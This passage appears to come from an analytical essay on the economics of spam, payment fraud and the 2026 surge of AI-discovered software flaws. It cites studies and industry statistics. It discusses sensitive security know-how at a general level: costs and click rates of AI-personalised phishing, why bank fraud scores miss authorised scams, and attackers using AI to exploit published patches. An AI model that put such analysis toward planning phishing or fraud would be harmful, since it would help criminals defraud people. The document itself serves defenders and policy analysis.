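Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam therefore did about $100 of damage for every dollar it brought in. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao found this ratio to be at least 100 times higher than for pollution from cars and three times higher than for car theft.

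Both numbers are rough. The revenue figure relies on studies like *Spamalytics*, in which researchers infiltrated a few spam operations and extrapolated from what they found. *Spamalytics* itself cautions strongly against using its conversion rates to justify assumptions about other spam. If spammers earned $1 billion a year, the ratio of cost to revenue would be 20. But the cost figure covers only the United States, while the revenue figure covers the world, so a worldwide ratio would be higher.

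Estimates of the damage also depend on the value placed on the time people spend on junk mail. At $20 an hour, $20 billion equals a billion hours, or about three hours a year for each American. Rao and Reiley considered their $20 billion figure conservative because other authors often cited $50 billion.

The ratio also leaves out any benefit to customers. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat non-deceptive commercial spam as a kind of advertising and argue that some people want to receive it. Storm's 28 customers presumably wanted what they tried to buy. But even if customers gained as much as spammers took in, Rao and Reiley's figures would still imply $50 of damage per dollar of benefit.

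Much of the harm from spam is the money spent on blocking it. Rao and Reiley observe that the total harm would be much higher without private spending on anti-spam technology. This spending doesn't show up in any count of successful scams, and it explains how the harm can stay large while hardly any spam reaches an inbox.

### Spam written by language models

By April 2025, language models wrote at least 51% of the spam in a large sample, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The email security company and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied mail sent between February 2022 and April 2025. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a scammer poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment.

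Nobody can tell for certain whether a model wrote a given email, so the researchers measured how often their detectors were wrong. They assumed that people wrote nearly all mail sent before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and counted anything the detectors flagged in that mail as a mistake. If a detector flags 1% of the old mail and 50% of the new, mistakes can't explain much of the difference. This method can't rule out that people have changed how they write since 2022, but such a change would have to be very large to account for half of all spam.

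Some figures for phishing are much higher. *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of AI-written phishing, cites a report that 82% of phishing emails use language models. The report comes from KnowBe4, which sells security training. I put more weight on the Barracuda figures because the researchers explained how they checked for errors.

The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes than those written by people, but were no more urgent in tone. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda's researchers suspect that spammers were testing which wording got past filters and attracted more clicks. Rewording would make a spammer's attempts less alike, and in the example above, repeated tries are worthwhile because the attempts differ.

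It is unclear whether AI-written spam gets past filters more often, because the Columbia researchers studied only messages that Barracuda had already detected. Spam volume has not obviously risen either. Spam made up a slightly smaller share of all email in 2025 than in 2022, although the share of spam written by AI rose from nearly nothing to half. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, said in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) that this was nothing to worry about as long as the spam remained text.

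AI doesn't seem to attract more clicks for bulk mail either. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. When everybody got the same text, 3.9% clicked, whether a person or a model had written it. Personalising the emails with AI raised this to 10.0%. The researchers' program searched the web for each person's email address, had one model summarise the results, and had another write the email. Emails that people had personalised by hand got clicks from 24.2% of recipients.

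A smaller study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), found no such gap between AI and people. In it, 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written personal emails, the same as for emails by human experts, and 12% clicked on ordinary scam emails. The study had only 101 participants spread over four kinds of email, or about 25 per group, so a result of 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Czybik and colleagues used freely available models without trying to get the best results from them, so their 10% probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve.

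Personalising a message with AI cost Czybik and colleagues about 3 cents. At 10 clicks per 100 messages, that is 30 cents per click, which is very little if a click can lead to a stolen password. But 3 cents is almost 400 times the price of sending a bulk message in 2008. If a filter stopped 99.9% of both kinds of message, a click would cost about $300 with personal messages and $2 with bulk ones. On these figures, personal messages are cheaper per click only if they are about 150 times as likely to pass the filter. They could well be, because a personal message has no identical copies for a filter to recognise.

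Personalised phishing may therefore grow even if bulk spam doesn't. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* estimates that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. This is an estimate of potential profit, though, and nobody has yet shown from real spammers' accounts that they earn more with AI.

### Language models as filters

Mail companies can use the same models to screen messages. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and never flagged a harmless one. The sample is too small to show that the model would be safe to use on everybody's mail. Even if all 381 emails had been harmless, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.8% of wanted mail would have had about a 5% chance of blocking none of them.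 Google said in 2015 that Gmail put less than 0.05% of wanted mail in the spam folder.

Cisco's ordinary email filter used to let some suspicious messages through because blocking them all would have stopped too much real mail. A language model now checks the most suspicious of these, and Cisco says it can block them safely. However, Cisco sells the product and gives no error rates for this step. If the claim is right, AI lets a filter become stricter without blocking more real mail, which older filters could rarely do.

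Kaspersky has built a detector for AI-written business email compromise. Such messages often contain no link or attachment for an ordinary filter to examine, so the writing is one of the few clues. Signs of AI will become a weaker clue as honest people use AI for their own mail. In the Bayesian calculation, if AI writes 14% of scam messages and 1% of ordinary business mail, signs of AI multiply the odds of a scam by 14, but if it writes 14% of both, they don't change the odds.

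AI is also weakening some of the older defences. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that attackers now vary their files so much that security teams see thousands of warning signs that never recur. Blocklists are of little use against signs that appear only once, so defenders have to judge each message by its content, which takes more computing than looking up an address.

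### Computing, lost mail and large providers

The cost of filtering depends on how much mail arrives, regardless of how much of it would have succeeded. If a language model could check a message for a hundredth of a cent, checking 120 billion spam messages a day would cost $12 million a day. The whole Storm pharmacy campaign brought in perhaps $7,000 a day. It therefore makes sense to use cheap filters first and save the language model for doubtful messages, as Cisco does. But if AI makes more messages doubtful, the language model has to check a larger share of the mail.

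Losing wanted mail to a spam filter usually does little harm per message, but the total harm is large. If a filter marks 0.05% of wanted mail as spam, someone who gets 40 wanted messages a day loses one about every 50 days. Most of these are probably unimportant, but the recipient has to look through the spam folder to find out. The sender may never learn why there was no reply.

Filters can hinder other defenders. APWG collects phishing emails that people forward to it, but reports that mail systems now block many of these as phishing. The number of spam campaigns it recorded fell by 45% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. APWG gives the blocked reports as a reason, so the drop is not good evidence that spam fell.

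Large providers have an advantage in filtering spam because they receive more copies of each campaign. Suppose a spammer sends a million similar messages to random addresses, and a filter can recognise the campaign once 100 copies have arrived. A provider with 30% of all mailboxes gets 300,000 copies and lets through one in 3,000. A provider with 0.1% of mailboxes and an equally good filter gets 1,000 copies and lets through one in ten. Small providers can narrow the gap by sharing warnings or buying a filter from a company that handles more mail.

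Many users have moved to a large email provider. Reiley and Rao argue that economies of scale in spam filtering have helped concentrate email among a few companies. Spam has become a minor nuisance for these companies' users. But people who run their own mail servers have to filter the same spam with far less information, and they depend on the large companies' filters to accept the mail they send.

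## Payment fraud and the systems that screen for it

A bank screening payments has much the same problem as a mail company filtering spam. The bank has about a second to judge whether a card payment comes from the customer or a thief. Its mistakes cost known sums of money, and banks report their losses to regulators and trade bodies, so statistics on payment fraud are better than those on spam.

### How a bank scores a payment

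A bank's software describes each payment by its features, such as the amount, the shop's country and whether the customer has used the same device before. A model trained on past payments combines these features into a risk score, usually an estimate of the probability of fraud. If the score is above a threshold, the bank refuses the payment or asks for more proof, such as a code sent to the customer's phone. Banks have used neural networks for this since the early 1990s, long before scammers had language models.

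The Bayesian calculation from spam filtering works here too. Suppose 1 in 10,000 payments is fraudulent, and past payments look like this:

| Feature | Share of fraudulent payments with it | Share of genuine payments with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Five times the usual amount | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Shop abroad | 50% | 5% | 10 |

All three together multiply the odds of fraud by 2,000, from 1:10,000 to 1:5. That is a probability of 17%, so even a payment with three strong warning signs is probably genuine. Real models also account for features that tend to occur together, as when somebody buys a new phone on holiday.

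The rarity of fraud makes most alerts false at any sensible threshold. Suppose a bank handles 10 million genuine payments and 1,000 fraudulent ones a day:

| Threshold | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Genuine payments flagged | Share of alerts that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| Medium | 800 | 200 | 50,000 | 1.6% |
| Low | 900 | 100 | 200,000 | 0.4% |

At the medium threshold, the model wrongly flags only one genuine payment in 200, but it still raises more than 60 false alerts for every fraudulent payment it catches.

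The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, puts the average fraud on a remote purchase at £132 in 2025. If a missed fraud costs the bank that much and a false alert costs it £2, the high threshold costs £76,000 a day and the medium one £126,400, so the bank chooses the high threshold, even though ten out of eleven alerts are still false. At these costs, stopping a payment is worthwhile if it has more than a 1.5% chance of being fraudulent.

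Now suppose that AI cuts the bank's cost per false alert to 20p and thieves' cost per attempt by a factor of ten, and that thieves make ten times as many attempts. The high threshold would cost the bank £661,000 a day, the medium one £274,000 and the low one £172,000, so the bank switches to the low threshold. An attempt now succeeds 10% of the time instead of 50%, but thieves get away with 1,000 frauds a day instead of 500. The bank also stops 200,000 honest customers a day instead of 5,000. Each false alert is cheaper for the bank, but a customer at a till may wait just as long as before. Thieves have reason to continue, because each attempt is a fifth as likely to succeed but costs a tenth as much.

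### From copied cards to remote purchases

The data on a bank card's magnetic stripe stays the same from one payment to the next, so a thief who hides a reader in a cash machine can copy it onto a blank card. This is known as skimming. A chip produces a different code for each payment, so data copied from one payment cannot be used for another. UK Finance attributes the long fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to the spread of chips. But a chip does not protect a purchase made by typing the card number into a website.

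Fraud on British cards developed as follows:

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card losses | £36.9m | £12.8m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Remote purchase losses | £432.3m | £470.2m | £395.7m | £423.5m |
| All card losses | £618.1m | £620.6m | £556.3m | £594.9m |
| Cards defrauded | 1.82m | 2.75m | 2.73m | 3.78m |
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 8.4p | 6.0p | 5.7p |
| Share of attempted fraud stopped, by value | 61% | 62% | 64% | 69% |

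Whether fraud fell or grew depends on the measure. Total losses barely changed, which means they fell in real terms, since consumer prices rose by more than a third. The number of defrauded cards doubled. Most of that increase came from remote purchases, where the average loss fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with this drop. Banks refund nearly all of these customers, but twice as many people now have to report a fraud and replace a card.

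Counterfeit fraud in Australia fell from A$30.9 million in 2017 to A$5.5 million in 2021, according to *Fraud Report 2022* (2022) by AusPayNet, the payments industry's own association. Finextra's *Chip technology shifts Australian fraud landscape* describes fraudsters turning from skimming to remote purchases as chips spread. Remote purchase fraud reached A$816 million in 2024, about A$300 million more than in 2022. If the entire drop in counterfeit fraud between 2017 and 2021 had moved online, it would have added only A$25 million. Chips arrived in Australia before 2017, so the full shift was larger than that, but most of the recent growth must have come from elsewhere, as online shopping gave thieves more opportunities than chips took away.

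Fraud also moves to countries with weaker checks. Criminals typically use counterfeit British cards in places that still accept the magnetic stripe. Since 2020, the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) has required strong customer authentication, a form of two-factor authentication. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found in a joint report (EBA, 2025) that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law does not require such authentication. Part of that gap may be because foreign purchases are riskier anyway. Australians face a milder version of the same pattern. According to AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jul 24*, remote fraud at domestic merchants fell by 11% to A$312 million in the year to June 2025, while at overseas merchants it stayed at A$434 million.

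### A steady rate and a growing total

Australia also gives the clearest example of a fraud rate that ended up where it started while the total grew. The last row comes from AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*, and the rows for 2023 and 2024 come from AusPayNet's *Australian Payment Fraud Report 2024* (2024) and AusPayNet's *2025 Australian Payment Fraud Report* (2025):

| | Card spending | Card fraud | Fraud per A$1,000 spent |
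|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A$789bn | A$576m | 73.0 cents |
| 2021 | A$865bn | A$495m | 57.3 cents |
| 2023 | about A$1,090bn | A$762m | 70.2 cents |
| 2024 | about A$1,160bn | A$913m | 78.8 cents |
| Year to June 2025 | about A$1,190bn | A$854m | 71.8 cents |

Between the first row and the last, spending rose 51% and fraud rose 48%. Somebody who spent A$1,000 ran about the same risk of fraud as in 2018, but thieves took A$278 million more a year.

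The rate varied considerably in between. According to Kavanagh's *Payment fraud rate falls*, AusPayNet credited the lower rate of those years to the rules for remote payments it introduced in 2019. If that is right, the rules worked for about three years before criminals found ways around them or moved to foreign shops that the rules did not cover.

The balance between criminals and banks is the chance that a fraud attempt succeeds. Multiplying it by the amount attempted per pound spent gives the amount stolen per pound spent. British banks also report the fraud they prevented, so these two factors can be roughly separated. In 2016, criminals attempted to take 21.8p of every £100 spent on cards and got 39% of it. In 2025, they attempted to take 18.5p and got 31%. By this measure, the balance moved towards the banks. The total value of attempts still rose by 20%, from £1.60 billion to £1.93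 billion, because card spending rose by about 40%.

Prevented fraud is harder to measure than losses. A bank that blocks a stolen card has to estimate what the thief would have taken. A thief who fails at one shop may try the same card at another, and both attempts could count as prevented fraud.

The European fraud rate looks even steadier, but it is too imprecise to rule out a rise. The EBA puts it at a stable 0.002% or so of the value of all payments, while the amount of fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. A rate rounded to one significant digit could rise by a fifth without appearing to change. Total payments also include very large transfers between companies, which can hide a rise in fraud against consumers. Fraud losses on European cards grew by 29% in 2024, almost certainly faster than card spending.

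All these series show that total fraud can rise a lot while the fraud rate stays constant. They do not show that cheaper attacks caused the increase, because thieves also had more payments to target. In the phishing example, by contrast, the number of mailboxes stayed the same and the sender tried more often.

### Persuading the account holder

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. A buyer may pay for a car that doesn't exist, or an investor may put savings into a fictitious fund. These scams made up 35% of British payment fraud losses in 2020. In the first half of 2026, they made up 48%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The number of cases was 25% higher than a year earlier.

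Cases of unauthorised fraud, in which the customer has not approved the payment, fell by 17% over the same year. Banks prevented £810.5 million of this fraud, down from the £870 million that UK Finance (2025) reported for the first half of 2025. They stopped about 70p of every pound attempted in both periods, so the value of attempts fell by roughly 5%. The exact change is uncertain because UK Finance revises its figures, but it looks as though some criminals switched from stealing directly from accounts to deceiving the account holders.

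Other countries report a similar shift. According to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025), manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent bank transfers in Europe in 2024, a share that had grown sharply in a year. The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026) reports a 35% rise in total losses. Transfers made up about a fifth of the Belgian cases but 83% of the money lost, because the average fraudulent transfer was €2,392 and the average card fraud was €129.

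Short-term trends are less reliable. Austrian losses in the first half of 2026 were €50.8 million, according to the country's central bank (OeNB, 2026). That was 12% more than a year earlier but 27% less than in the previous six months.

A filter built to catch thieves does badly against scams because it checks for signs that the payer is someone other than the account holder. A scam victim is the account holder, and their correct password and passcode make the payment look safer. For example, a customer might use their usual phone to send five times their usual amount to a scammer in the same country. In the earlier example, the large amount multiplies the odds of fraud by 10, but the familiar device multiplies them by 0.61 and the domestic recipient by 0.53, since both are more common in genuine payments than in thefts. The resulting probability is about 1 in 3,100, far below the 1.5% at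 which the bank would step in.

The bank also loses its simplest way of resolving an alert, which is to ask the customer whether they made the payment. This exposes theft because the victim says no, but a scam victim says yes and may have a story ready that the scammer supplied. Much of the deception also happens before the payment. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) notes that scammers have often been in contact with a victim for a long time on social media or other platforms, where banks can't see it.

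Scammers can also make large payments look normal by starting with small ones, so that the recipient is no longer new when the amounts become large. British romance scams, in which the victim believes they are in a relationship with the scammer, involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025.

Banks have had more success with scams that redirect a payment. In these, the victim means to pay a solicitor or a tax office, and the criminal supplies a different account number. A bank can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the account, and warn the customer if it doesn't. That check is useless when the victim means to pay the scammer. UK Finance reports the two groups separately:

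| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money redirected from the intended recipient | £220m | £139m |
| Money sent to the intended recipient, who was a scammer | £200m | £437m |

This resembles the shift from counterfeit cards to remote purchases, but here the second route grew much more than the first shrank. The timing is unclear because victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise they were defrauded, and some of the 2025 losses began well before then.

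Card thieves now use persuasion too. Criminals who already have a person's card number talk that person into revealing a one-time passcode, then use it to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. The bank's system receives a correct code, but the case counts as unauthorised fraud because the customer never approved a purchase.

### Cloned voices, invented people and AI screening

AI could help with most of these scams. A criminal can clone a voice from a short recording and call someone posing as their boss or bank. They can also generate documents and photographs for a synthetic identity, an invented person with a mix of real and false details, and open an account in that name.

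The most emphatic claims about AI-enabled fraud come from companies that sell fraud detection. Two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, describe deepfakes and synthetic identities getting past identity checks in a foreword to UK Finance's 2026 report. BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025 than in 2024, while authorised scams with a loss rose by only 7% across the industry. If both figures were right and comparable, an attempt would have been about a third less likely to succeed than in 2024. But BioCatch's count depends on what its own software detects, so better detection would also raise it.

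The official categories do not record whether a criminal used AI, but some of them ought to rise if cloned voices were working well. In 2025 they fell:

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the police or a bank | £55.5m | −18% |
| Impersonating a company's boss | £5.6m | −53% |
| Breaking into accounts through telephone banking | £7.9m | −53% |

UK Finance considers voice recognition still effective at protecting telephone banking, but says fewer people use the service. It attributes the fall in police and bank impersonation largely to publicity and to warnings during payment. There were only 197 cases of fraudsters impersonating bosses, so that figure could easily jump again. Cloned voices may well have made individual calls more convincing, but if so, other changes more than offset this in Britain that year.

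The evidence on false identities is mixed. UK Finance counted 13% fewer cards opened in other people's names in 2025. However, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the fraud-prevention organisation Cifas received over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for the first half of a year, with identity fraud and account takeover driving the rise. UK Finance leaves out attempts that cost nobody any money, so criminals could be trying more false identities while banks let fewer through, and its loss figures would not show it. Invented identities are also harder to count than stolen ones, because there is no victim to complain and the bank may write off the debt as an ordinary unpaid loan.

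Banks use AI to look for signs of manipulation as well as theft. A model can detect that a customer is typing hesitantly, or that the receiving account is new and has taken money from many strangers. Mobile networks in Britain have begun sending banks live signals that could show, for example, that the customer is on a long call with an unknown number. These signs are useful because having the victim log in correctly doesn't remove them.

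There is little independent evidence on how well such screening works. PYMNTS's *Banks Narrow Fraud Technology Divide but Deliver Uneven Results* (2026), a trade-press survey, found that smaller American banks had adopted similar kinds of technology, including AI, but still differed in their spending and losses. PYMNTS's *Fraud Becomes a Bigger Cost of Running a Neobank* (2026) reports that digital-only banks are spending far more on prevention while their losses keep rising. Either an arms race or growth in these banks' customer numbers could explain both increases.

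Open Banking (2026), which covers British payments started through third-party apps, reports feedback from firms that fraud is becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different, and that manipulating people is still the main method. The average loss fell to £676 in early 2026, while cases became more frequent. This could be because scams have become cheaper to run, which makes smaller thefts worth attempting, or because banks are intervening sooner.

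### What screening costs honest customers

UK Finance's statistics count the fraud that banks prevented but not the genuine payments they refused by mistake. UK Finance says the industry has made things harder for criminals without creating friction for consumers, but this is hard to believe when passcodes interrupt every honest customer who has to enter one.

Card fraud takes 5.7p of every £100 spent, so a bank that wrongly refused 6p of every £100 would block more honest spending than thieves steal. Most of the blocked spending isn't lost, because the customer can use another card or try again. But a refusal can still make the customer miss a train or lose the shop a sale, and a bank that ignores these external costs will set its threshold too low. In the example with £2 false alerts, the bank stops any payment with more than a 1.5% chance of fraud. If each false alert also costs the customer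 and the shop a combined £8, the threshold should be about 7%.

People who travel, have just moved or earn money irregularly also get more false alerts, because more of their payments look unusual. Businesses, by contrast, make large genuine payments so often that a fraudulent one doesn't stand out. UK Finance gives this as a reason why businesses suffer most of the losses from false invoices.

Scams require more intrusive checks than theft, because the bank has to find out why the customer is paying. Suppose one in 2,000 payments to a new recipient is a scam, and the bank spends five minutes questioning every customer who makes such a payment. Even if the questions exposed every scam, customers would spend about 167 hours on the phone for each scam exposed. The average purchase scam in Britain cost the victim £671 in 2025, so each hour would save £4. For investment scams, which cost about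 £14,900 on average, each hour would save £89.

It therefore makes sense to question people about large payments and let most small ones through. Scammers can respond by asking for less at a time. If AI did the questioning, the bank could afford to ask about small payments too, but customers would still spend the 167 hours.

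## AI-found software flaws and the rush to patch them in 2026

Repairing a software flaw removes it for good, while a bank that stops one scam still has to be ready for the next. In 2026, AI made flaws much cheaper to find, and more than twice as many became public as in any earlier year. Attackers also exploited more flaws. Defenders had to pay for all the repairs, and some officials and security experts think that hurried repairs helped cause a series of outages in November.

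### The life of a flaw

The person who finds a flaw is often a researcher from outside the company that makes the program. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the program's maintainers privately and gives them time to write a patch, traditionally 90 days. The maintainers then release the patch. At about the same time, they or another authorised organisation publish a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed software flaws. Each has its own number and usually a severity score from 0 to 10. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch.

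Installing patches can be the slowest step, because organisations don't always know what software they have. In 2021, a serious flaw in log4j, a component of many programs, became public. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, recalls defenders scrambling to find out whether they used log4j before they could start protecting themselves.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, observes that general-purpose AI models can be very good at finding flaws even though nobody built them for it. An AI company that makes its model better at programming therefore probably improves both attackers' and defenders' tools. Attackers have begun to use such models. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker Google had seen with a method of exploiting an unknown flaw that it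 believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the plan first.

Defenders also reveal a flaw to attackers when they publish the patch for it. In early 2026, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. According to Greig (2026), in *Google*, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were doing so by the seventh. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has since found an automated system exploiting patched flaws without human input.

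Whether publishing a patch makes people safer depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway. Suppose 1,000 companies run a program, and 900 of them would install a patch before anyone could exploit the flaw. If the maintainers do nothing, attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw, which would let them break into all 1,000 companies, or an average of 50 companies. If the maintainers publish a patch, attackers are certain to learn about the flaw but can break into only the 100 companies that install late, which is twice the average without a patch.

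Now suppose AI raises the attackers' chance of finding the flaw to 50%. Doing nothing then puts 500 companies at risk on average, while publishing the patch still puts 100 at risk. Publishing reduces the average number at risk whenever the attackers' chance of finding the flaw is higher than the share of companies that install the patch late. AI therefore strengthens the case for publishing patches, although late companies are worse off after publication in both examples. The comparison also slightly understates the benefit of publishing, because attackers ignore most published flaws.

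### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, Greig reports. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built from the CVE catalogue, has somewhat different totals but a similar trend, and it continues into December. Microsoft's monthly fixes rose even faster:

| 2026 | CVEs published (Epoch AI) | Flaws fixed by Microsoft |
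|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | about 100 |
| April | 5,649 | about 100 |
| July | 9,756 | 622 |
| September | 14,922 | 975 |
| October | 17,001 | 1,415 |
| November | 17,223 | more than 1,200 |

The Microsoft figures for September and October, and the average of about 100 a month before June, come from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. The July figure comes from *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). The November figure comes from the security company Qualys, as reported in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). These sources may count slightly differently, but that could not explain a tenfold rise.

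The year's 100,000th CVE appeared on 13 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by that afternoon. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted only 97,664 by the next morning, but its total for all of 2025 was 48,150.

The use of AI to find flaws is probably the main reason for the surge. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told reporters that it accounts for most of what the company is seeing. Very little of the surge comes directly from Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, which VulnCheck credits with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The other AI-found flaws come from many researchers and companies using various tools.

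Bookkeeping has also inflated the count. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes, including organisations clearing their backlogs of unpublished records and the growing amount of software. Many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are also getting their first thorough inspection. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* adds that two large cataloguers had been filling in old records. But none of this explains why Microsoft, which catalogues the flaws in its own products, fixed 14 times as many flaws in October as in a typical month before June.

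The additional flaws are not mostly trivial. In Epoch AI's data, 48% of the CVEs published in January and 46% of those published in November had a severity score of high or critical. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google found half of AI-discovered flaws could let an attacker remotely run programs on someone else's computer.

Public disclosure also lags well behind discovery. Anthropic said in May that Claude had produced 23,019 findings. The Next Web reports that when VulnCheck later checked Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures, it listed only 1,611 of them, and that 126 had become CVEs. Some of the findings may be duplicates or mistakes, but many flaws probably still need to be confirmed, fixed and published.

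### How many flaws attackers used

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list covers flaws known to have been used in real attacks. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) compared its growth with that of the CVE catalogue. By the end of September, CVEs were up 105% on a year earlier, but additions to the KEV list were up only 37%. Additions had risen 30% the year before, and another 30% rise would have meant only 5% fewer additions in 2026, so the year was not far above the existing trend.

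Microsoft's figures look even more reassuring. Attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws it fixed in September. Of the 1,415 it fixed in October, 85 were critical and attackers had exploited one, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). But Talos published the October figure on the day Microsoft released the patches, so it could not include flaws exploited later by attackers who studied the patches and targeted companies that had not installed them.

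Google found a larger increase than Talos. It counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is a rise of two thirds, from about 11 a month to about 18. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google itself put the growth in exploitation at almost 100%. Google's figure may be higher because it compared the same months of each year.

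VulnCheck's numbers are higher still. Bressers said in November that attackers had exploited 1,363 of the year's 100,000 flaws. VulnCheck's count for 2025 was 422 out of more than 40,000, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. By these counts, the number of exploited flaws tripled. But VulnCheck also says the exploited share has held steady at about 1.4%, which would mean the number only doubled. The 2025 count may have been low because evidence of an attack often turns up months later.

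Estimates of the increase in exploited flaws range from about a third to a tripling. Attackers are exploiting more flaws in total, but they do not seem to be exploiting a much larger share of published flaws. Australian card fraud followed the same pattern.

The share of catalogued flaws known to be exploited is hard to interpret. Dividing Talos's two growth rates suggests that it fell by about a third. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploited flaws, does not divide one count by the other, partly because the CVE programme has let more organisations issue CVE numbers, which adds to the catalogue without adding to the list of exploited flaws. The two counts also cover different flaws, since about a third of the entries in Talos's KEV figures were catalogued in 2025 or earlier.

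A KEV entry also doesn't record the number of attacks. A flaw that one spy used against one embassy counts the same as a flaw that criminals used against 10,000 companies. If attackers used AI to hit ten times as many victims through the same flaws, the list would not grow. The list gives the date the agency added a flaw, which may be long after the first attack. The 37% figure is therefore not an upper limit on the growth in attacks.

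These sources agree more on how attackers are using AI. Google attributes the increase mainly to the rapid exploitation of a small number of high-risk flaws, rather than to many previously unknown ones. It suggests attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to search for new flaws. Rosendahl's figures fit this. Of the 2026 flaws on the KEV list, 29% joined it on the day they became public, barely more than in 2025. If attackers had been finding many more flaws before defenders did, that share should have risen more.

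Published patches also seem to lead to attacks sooner. Carrier Management (2026) quotes an adviser at the security company Recorded Future as saying that attackers took 24 hours on average to exploit a flaw in 2026, down from 72 hours the year before. Averages like this cover only the flaws that attackers exploited, so most patches are less urgent than the figure suggests. VulnCheck's figures were less alarming. In July it counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers had exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

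### Why defenders hurry

A company's average number of published but unpatched flaws is the rate at which patches arrive multiplied by the time it takes to install them. Suppose a company uses all of Microsoft's products and needs 14 days to test and install a patch. If Microsoft fixes 100 flaws a month, the company has about 47 unpatched flaws on average, and if Microsoft fixes 1,415, it has about 660. To get back to 47 at that rate, the company would have to install every patch within a day.

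That would leave almost no time for testing. The company could instead patch the dangerous flaws quickly and the rest slowly, but it would have to know which ones are dangerous. Severity scores don't narrow the list enough. In November, 7,995 CVEs were scored high or critical. If attackers exploit 1.4% of all CVEs, they will exploit only about 240 of that month's flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether outsiders can reach the affected system and how much the business depends on it.

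The surge might do companies little harm if they could reliably pick out the dangerous flaws. Help Net Security reports that, as of mid-2026, the burden of patching flaws that attackers were using or seemed likely to use soon had stayed flat. But companies identify these flaws partly from attacks on other companies, and the first company attacked gets no warning.

Many organisations have added staff instead. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own employees on patching flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had exposed. If each contractor costs $150,000 a year, the contractors alone cost $150 million a year. Talos has also had to spend more to keep up with the flaws that Microsoft and other large companies tell it about in advance. Dontje thinks large companies can manage the pressure but reports that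 open-source projects are getting flooded.

If attackers and defenders adopt AI equally, defenders should also need less effort per flaw, and finding one clearly does take less effort now. But Bank of America would not need thousands of people if AI had made testing and installing patches equally easy. AI has reduced only part of the work of defence, and making flaws easier to find means there are more patches to test and install, which still takes a lot of work.

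### The outages of November

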